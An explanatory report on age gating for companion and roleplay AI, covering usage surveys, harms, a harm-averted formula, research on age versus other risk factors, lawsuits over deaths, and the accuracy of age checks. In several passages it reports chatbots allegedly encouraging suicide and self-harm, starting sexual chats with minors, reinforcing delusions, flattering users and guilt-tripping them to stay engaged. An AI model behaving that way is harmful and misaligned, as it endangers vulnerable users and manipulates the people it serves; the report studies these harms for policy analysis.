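# Age gating as a safety measure for companion and roleplay AI

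## What companion AI is and how an age gate is meant to work

Companion AI is a chatbot that sustains an ongoing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Roleplay AI is a chatbot that plays a character in an open-ended story or scene with the user. The two often overlap, since a character the user talks to every evening for six months is hard to tell from a companion. Two of the best-known services are Replika, which gives each user a companion to talk to, and Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have written. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. The service still runs, but the company will wind it down if no workable bid arrives.

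Lawmakers and companies increasingly try to make these chatbots safer with an age gate, which is any rule that makes access to a service or feature depend on the user's age. The cutoff is usually 18, and "minor" here means anyone under 18 unless a particular law sets another age. For an age gate to help, the service has to identify minors and block their access. The minors must not get around the block or find the same thing elsewhere, and losing access has to spare them some harm. The gate is not meant to restrict adults, including those who are lonely, ill or dependent on the chatbot. Its value as a safety measure therefore depends on both how well it protects minors and how much of the total harm affects them.

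### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A companion app runs on a language model, a program that generates text. The model does not retain earlier messages by itself, so each time the user writes, the app sends it a description of the persona, stored notes about the user from earlier sessions, and the recent conversation. The model then generates the next reply in character. The persona description keeps the voice consistent, and the notes carry names, worries and shared jokes from one day to the next. The chat has no natural end because there is no task to complete.

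Designers understood the value of building a relationship with users long before current models. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) traces the idea to "relational agents", programs meant for repeated encounters, and to a month-long study in which Bickmore and Picard showed that deliberate relationship-building can affect users' liking, trust and willingness to continue. The later social chatbot XiaoIce combined emotional understanding with a model of the individual user, and its makers optimised it for sustained engagement. Memory makes a companion recognisable across sessions, as *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) observes in a study of teenagers' overreliance, so an interruption or a memory failure can hurt. A teenager whom an age gate cuts off from such a companion may feel it as a loss.

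None of this requires a companion app. General chatbots such as ChatGPT also store facts about their users and follow instructions about tone and character, and *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people who have romantic relationships through them, though they weren't designed for it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave 110 people who already used AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. This suggests that repeated use accounts for much of why people come to see a chatbot as a companion, though these participants may have brought the habit from their earlier use.

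People also come to use chatbots as companions without intending to. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users studied chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% described theirs with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". *Digital Companionship* (2025) calls the pattern "fluid use" and reports that about half of the Replika users interviewed combined an emotional relationship with practical tasks, such as help with writing. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines a companion by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it, a definition that still applies when people use the same system for both practical and emotional purposes.

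It is hard to decide which chatbots an age gate should cover. A rule limited to apps marketed as companions misses people who have befriended ChatGPT, but extending it to every chatbot capable of friendship would also bring in chatbots used for homework help.

### How many people use it

Estimates of how many young people use companion AI vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. An age gate at 18, the usual cutoff, would block some of these companion users and admit the rest.

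For younger children, an Australian survey best illustrates the problem of defining companion AI. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that 8% had ever used an AI companion. But 79% had used a companion or a general assistant, and 54% of those users, or about 43% of all the children, had done so for what eSafety classes as companion-type purposes. That category is broad and includes asking for advice about physical health. Only 22% of the users had chatted about their feelings or the challenges in their lives.

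American surveys show the same spread. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites an earlier finding by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had interacted with AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Differences in country and age range are unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 72%. Questions about behaviour are more useful than questions about labels. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of all children surveyed would take such problems to a chatbot first.

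The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports use by 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds in the United States. The institute concludes that age gating does not appear to be working. That is fair for the current rule, but we can infer little from it about stricter gates, because a service can set a minimum age in its terms of use without checking anyone's age.

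Adults use AI in these ways too. In May 2026, researchers at Elon University found that 27% of American adult internet users had turned to a chatbot for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 29, 38% among those 30 to 49, 17% among those 50 to 64 and 14% among those over 65 (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Most had used ChatGPT (83%) and few had used Character.AI (8%).

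The 27% figure is broad because it includes people who had only used a chatbot for fun. Of everyone counted, 20% had used AI for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Romantic use looks more common among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly interacted with a romantic AI companion.

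### The harms at issue

Age gates are best suited to preventing sexual content with minors, because age is part of how that harm is defined. Under Australian rules, minors should not have access to sexually explicit chats, even where adults lawfully may. According to eSafety, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports worldwide that involved pornography between July and September 2025. Among American 9- to 17-year-olds who use chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that an AI had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age.

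Encouragement of self-harm is the most serious of the other harms, and bereaved families have sued companies over it. It covers replies that promote suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, or that give instructions for them. Adults vent suicidal feelings to chatbots too, as several respondents wrote in the Elon survey.

Dependence means the user finds it hard to stop. One in five American children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, said a month without it would be hard. Those answers cover homework as well as friendship, so they overstate dependence on companions. A related worry is that users withdraw from other people when a chatbot becomes easier to reach than a friend. Gallup and Common Sense Media both found more loneliness among users who relied on AI more heavily or treated it more like a companion, but warned that their surveys cannot show whether the loneliness came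 first.

Two more harms come from the chatbot's replies. It can reinforce delusions by agreeing with a false belief and elaborating on it, and it can manipulate users to keep them engaged, for instance by trying to make them feel guilty when they leave. Of the adults in the Elon survey who used AI as a companion, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. Nobody checked these impressions against transcripts. The same people reported benefits more often than harms, with 77% often or sometimes feeling better after using AI and 16% feeling worse. Any safeguard that removes access to the chatbot therefore removes its benefits as well as its harms.

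### Three kinds of safeguard

An age gate needs a way to learn the user's age, and age assurance is the umbrella term for these methods. Age verification relies on a trusted record such as an identity document, age estimation uses a physical feature, usually the face, and age inference predicts age from behaviour, such as what the user writes. Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chat for users under 18 is an age gate on one feature. Some rules change a service's features and defaults for minors instead of excluding them, an approach called age-appropriate design, which depends on age assurance just as much.

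A vulnerability-based safeguard responds to signs of risk in a person's situation or behaviour, whatever their age. Character.AI told eSafety that it directed users to help when it detected self-harm or eating-disorder material. This is a simple form of crisis protocol, a set procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, three smaller companion services, had no such measure during the period eSafety examined. Users can also start a safeguard themselves. Gambling services, for example, have long offered self-exclusion, which lets a person make a binding request to be barred for a set time.

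A universal protection applies to every user without checking their age or vulnerability. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from giving anyone instructions for suicide.

Real proposals mix these approaches. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against age checks for all users and against banning minors from chatbots. Ambrose prefers measures such as a standard response to children's suicidal thoughts and disclosure of paid content, but also wants one form of age gate. Parents could set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps would then have to block the child from age-restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would miss every child whose parents never switch it on.

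### What an age gate can achieve

The steps that an age gate depends on combine into a simple product:

share of total harm averted = m × d × (1 − e) × h

Here m is the share of all harm that falls on minors, and d is the share of minors whom the service correctly identifies. The variable e is the share of identified minors who either regain access or find an equivalent service (substitution). Among those who do neither, h is the share of harm that losing access prevents. It is less than 1 because some of that harm would have happened anyway.

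Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 200 of them minors, and each adult suffers one unit of harm a year while each minor suffers two. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Step | Value | Units of harm remaining in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All harm | | 1,200 |
| Falls on minors (m) | 1/3 | 400 |
| Falls on minors whom the service identifies (d) | 0.8 | 320 |
| Falls on those who stay out (1 − e) | 0.6 | 192 |
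| Losing access prevents it (h) | 0.5 | 96 |

The realistic gate prevents 96 of 1,200 units of harm, or 8%. No single step looks like a failure, but the losses at each step multiply. A perfect gate, one that caught every minor, could not be bypassed and eliminated all their harm, would prevent 400 units, a third of the total. Better age checks cannot raise the figure above m, minors' share of the total harm. A protection for all users that prevented a tenth of each user's harm would prevent 120 units, more than the realistic gate does.

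An age gate would avert more harm if m, the share of harm that falls on minors, were higher. If each minor suffered eight times as much as each adult, m would be two thirds and the imperfect gate would avert 16% of all harm. m also varies by type of harm. It is 1 by definition for sexual content with minors, but could be low for reinforced delusions.

The formula treats all minors as alike, but they differ. Suppose the 40% of identified minors who get round the gate are the most attached users and suffer 70% of the harm in that group. The gate then averts 48 units of harm instead of 96. Substitution can even make the gate harmful overall if the new service has weaker safeguards than the old one. A false negative, in which the service takes a minor for an adult, lowers d, but the formula leaves out false positives and the burden they place on adults taken for minors.

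A defender of age gates can also object to measuring the benefit against total harm across all users. Societies commonly accept stronger duties towards children than towards adults, and a legislator may care mainly about the 400 units of harm that fall on minors. The same imperfect gate averts 24% of that harm. This is a reasonable priority, and under it m no longer matters, though d, e and h still do.

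## Whether age or other factors predict harm

An age gate can avert a large share of all harm only if minors suffer a large share of it, the quantity m in the four-step product. This requires that minors make up much of a service's users or that each minor suffers much more than each adult. The case for age gating usually rests on the second claim, which is reasonable and has some support from developmental psychology, but researchers have hardly tested it on companion AI. The studies that compare age with other predictors mostly cover adults, and two of them found more dependence or problematic use among older participants.

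### Why minors may be at greater risk

The best-supported part of the developmental case concerns self-control. In the standard account of adolescence, the brain systems behind reward and emotion become highly responsive in the early and middle teens, while the prefrontal regions that support self-control keep maturing into the twenties. Teenagers may therefore find it harder to leave a conversation that has no natural end or to resist a dangerous impulse. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and studies, includes a paper by Chamarthi and colleagues that applies this account to chatbots. It proposes that simulated empathy and the reinforcement of unusual beliefs could worsen psychotic symptoms in adolescents. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure how often this happens.

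A second argument is that companion AI may hinder teenagers' social and sexual development. Teenagers learn to handle disagreement, rejection and consent largely by practising with other people, and a companion that never objects or gets bored offers poor practice. A 13-year-old also has little or no experience to compare sexual roleplay with, whereas an adult usually has some. The argument is plausible, but companion AI is too new for anyone to have followed its teenage users into adult relationships.

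Minors may also find it harder to separate fiction from a relationship. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that teenagers may struggle to understand a chatbot's limitations, and that rising isolation and mental illness among the young add to the danger. Teenagers also tend to mention suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes tests in which most chatbots offered crisis resources even when researchers imitated this. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed, 44% of the replies were harmful. A test that uses only teenage profiles cannot show whether adults get better replies.

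None of this gives a reason to expect risk to drop sharply at 18. If self-control matures into the twenties, a 19-year-old has nearly the same self-control as a 17-year-old, but the gate admits only the 19-year-old.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known cases involve minors. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Another family sued, alleging that a chatbot encouraged their 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News.

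Adults have died in similar circumstances. The table lists cases chosen to show the range of ages, so its even split between minors and adults is not evidence of their relative risk.

| Person | Age | Chatbot | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl in Colorado | 13 | Character.AI | Confided suicidal thoughts to one character; had sexual conversations with others, which the chatbots often started |
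| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | Intense attachment to a character, according to the lawsuit; earlier mental health struggles |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | Discussions of nihilism, death and suicide, according to his parents' lawsuit |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | Family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach"; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | ChatGPT | Lawsuit alleges that the chatbot goaded him to ignore his family |
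| Man in Belgium | 30s | Chai | Extreme anxiety about climate change; the chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that his death could save the planet |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | ChatGPT | Alleged emotional reliance on the chatbot |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | 76 | Meta's "Big sis Billie" | Episodes of confusion; died after a fall on his way to meet the woman he believed he was talking to |

It is established that these people died and that they had talked to chatbots, often at length. In several cases relatives have released transcripts. It is still disputed whether they would have lived without the chatbot. The January settlements do not answer this, because Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings and no court ruled on the cause of death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental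 health. Raine's parents and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. His parents say the chatbot offered to help with a suicide note, while the company says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier.

New suits continue to come from both age groups. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sues technology companies, filed three against OpenAI in October, including the one over Habib's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. Clinicians can weigh causes better than litigants can. In one case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

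### Why a list of cases gives no rate

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and one in 10,000 people like them dies by suicide each year. Then 10,000 users will die by suicide that year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Many of them will leave transcripts that look terrible in hindsight. These figures are invented, but any product with this many users will have such cases. Judging a chatbot by its cases can also understate its benefits, since a death it helped to prevent never becomes a case.

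Comparing minors with adults is even harder, because it requires knowing how many users are in each group, how heavily they use the chatbot, and how many would have died anyway, which differs by age.

The most systematic list is in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), which covers 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, that described 36 cases. Of the 57 articles that gave the person's age, 21 (37%) concerned minors. The share was much higher in articles about deaths (19 of 37, or 51%) than in those about other outcomes, such as psychiatric hospitalisation (2 of 20). All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, while 34 of the 51 about ChatGPT concerned adults.

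These percentages are not estimates of m. Chung and colleagues counted articles, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, which suggests that litigation determines much of what gets reported. A teenager's death probably attracts more coverage than a middle-aged man's breakdown. Only four of the articles considered any alternative explanation, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents.

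### What happens to users over time

To learn how chatbots affect their users, researchers have to follow people other than those in the news. In a much-cited trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

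Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03, on a scale of 1 to 4) and more emotionally dependent (0.10, on a scale of 1 to 5). They also socialised less. These results have attracted the most attention, but time spent with the chatbot was not randomised. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88.

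The randomised comparisons showed smaller differences. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text, and slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal conversation than with open-ended conversation. The adjustment is questionable because the assigned mode affected how long people talked. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people better or worse off. Participants used it for about five minutes a day on average, far less than someone with an AI partner would.

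Three longer studies from 2026 reflect ordinary use more closely, but they did not randomly assign participants. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Moen's (2026) summary for an app company, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, more use of social chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn described the analyses as exploratory and urged caution.

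*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Users who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, and the indirect effects through continued use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. If that effect is typical, most users lose very little well-being. A small average effect does not rule out serious harm to a few people, however. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out by the follow-up.

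In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked people why they used AI. A year later, they measured problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Among their 114 adults, those with any social motive, such as relieving loneliness, later scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those with none. In their statistical model, using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, and frequency of use accounted for 22%. They measured this emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the scale.

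Some of these scales may also not distinguish emotional dependence from the ordinary reliance of someone who uses AI for work, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A high score is a reason for concern, but it is not a diagnosis.

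### Age against the other predictors

Several of these studies also tested whether age predicted the outcome. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) was designed around age, comparing 179 chatbot users aged 18 to 24 with 182 aged 48 to 54. The coefficients below come from different models and scales, so their direction is more informative than their size.

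| Study | Result for age | Results for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Older participants became more emotionally dependent (0.02) | Earlier use of companion chatbots predicted dependence (0.12); a stronger tendency to attach to others predicted loneliness (0.11) |
| Suh and colleagues | Older participants reported more problematic use (0.24) | Overall motivation to use AI predicted it (0.37); earlier loneliness, impulsivity and mental health conditions did not |
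| Zhang and colleagues | Older users reported more intensive use a year later (0.11) | Intensive use at the start predicted it more strongly (0.43) |
| Greenwood and Shang | Younger adults used chatbots more and found them more comforting | Attachment anxiety, or worry about being loved, predicted finding chatbots easier to deal with than people (0.33) |

Two of the four studies thus found more dependence or problematic use at older ages, the opposite of what the premise of age gating would suggest. But this is weak evidence. Fang and colleagues call their analysis of personal traits exploratory, and neither of the preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concerned age. Only three of the 114 people in the study by Suh and colleagues were under 26, and we can infer almost nothing about 14-year-olds from a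 difference between people in their thirties and fifties.

The null results for loneliness and mental illness are just as weak. Suh and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect modest effects. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed, so the study may have lost the people most at risk.

Greenwood and Shang offer the most useful clue about how age and vulnerability combine. Their younger group was lonelier (5.7 against 4.9 on a scale of 3 to 9) and more anxious about close relationships (3.0 against 2.3 on a scale of 1 to 5). Lonelier participants were more likely to find chatbots easier than people only in the younger group, though this difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Youth may therefore matter partly because young people are more often lonely and insecure,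 which would make age an imperfect proxy for the real risk factors. However, the study measured appeal, and chatbots can appeal to lonely people without harming them. All the participants were also adults, whom an age gate would admit.

How a person uses the chatbot seems to matter too. In the 2025 survey of chatbot users reported in *The Rise of AI Companions*, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among intensive users. Older users had slightly higher well-being overall, but this does not show that chatbots harm younger users more. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* identifies social anxiety as another likely factor and cautions against treating frequent use as dependence.

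Most of the evidence on minors comes from one-time surveys. The Gallup survey linked using AI as a friend with loneliness, but Gault also reports that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Greenwood and Shang cite a study of Dutch adolescents that found no relationship between how often they used chatbots and how lonely they were. None of the four studies in the table reports separate results for minors, so they can't show how much greater the risk is for minors than for adults. Defenders of age gates can fairly reply that missing evidence doesn't prove safety, and that lawmakers often restrict products for children before anyone has measured the harm.

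### Who benefits

How much people lose when an age gate excludes them depends on how much the chatbot was helping them. The strongest evidence of benefit is for brief relief from loneliness. In five studies by De Freitas and colleagues, which Moen summarises, people felt less lonely after chatting with an AI companion for about 15 minutes. Chatting with the AI relieved loneliness as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In the longest study, which 922 people completed, people were less lonely after using the chatbot than the comparison group was on four of seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than the chatbot's performance did.

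People who feel less lonely right after a conversation may not stay that way. Li, Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to two weeks of texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the students paired with a peer had briefly met in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Even so, the companion did no better than a journal over two weeks, which makes it a weak treatment for loneliness.

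Studies disagree about whether companion AI helps or harms the loneliest people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the very lonely. A study of 1,200 Chinese students, which Moen also summarises, found nearly the reverse, with feeling supported by a chatbot having a compensating benefit only for those who already had strong support from people. Zhang Qiyang and colleagues in Singapore make a broader claim in line with the second study. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they think well-connected people use a companion for practice while isolated people use it as a replacement. The findings could both hold if lonely people feel better with a chatbot than without one but make less effort to find company.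 Testing this would require a long trial that randomly assigned access.

The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3%, or about 30 people, reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. The survey also leaves out anyone who had quit the app in distress or died. But these reports still deserve some weight if the deaths are treated as evidence of harm.

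*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave Amazon Echo voice assistants, a simpler technology than companion AI, to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months. It fell more among those whose device had a screen, possibly because the screen also allowed video calls with relatives.

The evidence that companion and roleplay AI benefits minors is as limited as the evidence that it harms them. The experiments recruited adults or university students, so extending their results to a 14-year-old means assuming that teenagers respond much as adults do, which defenders of age gates reject.

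### How large m could be

Two numbers determine m. Let p be minors' share of a service's users and r the average harm per minor divided by the average harm per adult. Then

m = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If minors are a tenth of users and suffer, on average, three times as much harm each as adults, they suffer 25% of all harm. For minors to suffer half of all harm, each would have to suffer nine times as much as an adult. If minors are a fifth of users, four times as much is enough. Minors' share of the harm therefore depends as much on who uses a service as on how vulnerable minors are, and it should be higher for a roleplay app popular with teenagers than for a general assistant that mostly adults use.

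Nobody has measured r. The news reports collected by Chung and colleagues would imply an r of about 4 for deaths if minors were a fifth of users, and about 9 if they were a tenth. Both figures are probably too high, because a child's death receives much more attention, but even much lower figures would mean that a minor is at greater risk than an adult. For deaths, an m of a half is therefore better treated as a high guess than as a midpoint.

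For reinforced delusions, m looks much lower. Nearly all reports of nonfatal psychiatric harm concern adults, and serious mental illness often begins after 18. For loneliness and dependence, there is no good evidence that r is far from 1. If r is close to 1, m is roughly minors' share of users, and even a perfect age gate would leave most of that harm in place on services with mostly adult users.

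## How services determine age and how often they are wrong

An age gate can protect only the minors whom a service identifies, represented by d in the four-step product. Services can verify, estimate or infer a user's age, ask the user for it, or accept a signal or credential from someone else who knows it. Every method produces some false negatives, which are minors it misses and which lower d, and some false positives, which are adults who lose access or have to prove their age. Making a test stricter to catch more minors usually flags more adults too.

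### Self-declaration and identity documents

The simplest method is to ask users for their birth date and compare it with the service's minimum age. Children can lie, and many under 13 use chatbots that officially exclude them. Some services do not ask every user. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use Google's Gemini without an account and that registering with ChatGPT is voluntary, whereas Anthropic requires every user to register.

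A stated age is still useful when it is under 18, because few adults have a reason to pretend to be children. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), people who say at sign-up that they are under 18 automatically get extra safeguards. The company treats an adult birth date as only one clue among several.

In a document check, the user submits a photo of a passport, driving licence or similar record. Software reads the date of birth and compares the picture on the document with a live selfie, to stop a teenager from using a parent's licence. Persona, the identity company that OpenAI uses, works this way. Because the check gives an exact date of birth, the service needs no margin for error around the legal age. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation* concludes that verification is the better tool where the risks are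 high.

A teenager may still pass a document check with the ID of an older sibling who looks similar, or an adult may complete the check and hand over the account. Adults without a valid document can't pass, and others refuse because they don't want to link their identity to intimate conversations. Documents are also less useful for proving that someone is 15 than for proving that someone is an adult, since many younger teenagers don't carry photo identification or don't have any.

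### Facial age estimation

Facial age estimation guesses a person's age from a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known age uses features such as skin texture and bone structure to estimate either the person's age or whether they are above a set age. The service can then delete the picture. The process typically takes 40 seconds or less, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which reports on the estimation tools in an Australian government-funded trial.

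Services set the threshold above the legal age because age estimates are often wrong by several years. Under a common rule called Challenge-25, anyone whose face looks younger than 25 must prove their age in another way. A 17-year-old then passes the face check only if the software overestimates their age by about eight years.

The most detailed independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. By August 2025 it had results for 33 algorithms. The table shows the latest entry from each of six developers, tested on the immigration office photos. Of all 33, Idemia's algorithm let through the fewest 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's the most.

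| Developer | Average error at ages 18–24 (years) | 14-year-olds judged 25 or over | 17-year-olds judged 25 or over | 20-year-olds judged 25 or over | 17-year-olds judged 28 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 2.6 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Regula | 2.2 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Yoti | 3.3 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% | 1.9% |
| ROC | 3.2 | 0.4% | 6.8% | 27.7% | 1.3% |
| Neurotechnology | 3.2 | 5.8% | 16.9% | 30.2% | 2.7% |
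| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 71.7% | 26.3% |

(NIST calls a minor who passes a false positive, because its tests look for adults. For a gate that looks for minors, the same error is a false negative.)

The median algorithm passed 7.8% of 17-year-olds at an age threshold of 25, but the rate could range from one in 50 to one in two depending on which supplier a service chooses. A law that only requires "facial age estimation" does not limit that rate.

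The technology has improved. In 2014 NIST found that a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 even with the best algorithm. Between then and 2024, the lowest average error on a shared set of visa photos fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of wrongful passes at a threshold of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, in the May 2026 results. The article does not specify which ages this covers. If it refers to 17-year-olds, the lowest rate has barely changed since August 2025.

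The safety margin also inconveniences young adults. With Idemia's algorithm, only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds look 25 or over, so most people of these ages need a second check. Hanaoka and colleagues estimate that this algorithm would send 14% of adults to a second check, but they gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so even a perfect estimator would send 13% of adults to a second check. The share would be far higher on a roleplay app whose adults are mostly in their early twenties, and the face scan would mainly add a step before a document check.

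### Why average error says little about a 17-year-old

Companies usually advertise mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. But an age gate's ability to keep minors out depends on how often the software overestimates their age by more than the safety margin, and these large overestimates hardly affect the average. ROC's and Neurotechnology's algorithms had the same average error of 3.2 years among 18- to 24-year-olds, yet Neurotechnology's passed 17-year-olds two and a half times as often.

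In a simple model, the share of minors who pass an age estimate depends heavily on how far the threshold is set above 18. Suppose the estimates for teenagers aged 17 and a half follow a bell curve centred on their true age, with an average error of 2.5 years (a standard deviation of 3.1). With this same error, about 44% of them pass if the threshold is 18, and fewer than 1% pass if it is 25.

The rates that NIST measured at 25 are higher than this model predicts. One reason is that some people look older than they are to almost any algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues tested algorithms on photographs of Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The six algorithms in the original evaluation nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years. A 17-year-old whose age is overestimated by that much would pass for 25 with a further error of about three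 years.

Estimates also vary between pictures of the same person. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, they changed when he talked, smiled or took off his glasses. This variation gives a determined teenager a reason to try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 18% of the time. Retrying probably helps less than that in practice, because some of the error comes from the person's face and recurs across pictures, and because a service can limit retries. But the NIST evaluation did not cover repeated attempts, make-up, disguises or deliberate attacks, so its figures probably overstate how well the technology would work on teenagers in practice.

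Companies' own figures need the same care. Yoti reports an average error of 1.1 years for 13- to 17-year-olds and 2.1 years for 18- to 24-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. Yoti also says its software estimates that 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds are under 21. For 18- to 24-year-olds, NIST measured an average error for Yoti's algorithm of 3.3 years on immigration office photos and 4.3 years on border photos, which come from webcams and vary more in pose and contrast. Different photos may explain much of the gap between Yoti's and NIST's results. The 99.3% figure also combines 13-year-olds, whom the software rarely mistakes for adults, with 17-year-olds, whom it mistakes for adults far more often.

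The Australian trial has the same gap. Its best systems had average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years, and with a one-year margin most systems correctly recognised at least 92% of adults, but neither figure shows how many 17-year-olds passed. The Age Check Certification Scheme warns in its report that estimation cannot enforce an exact age limit, and that adults wrongly stopped by a safety margin will need other checks.

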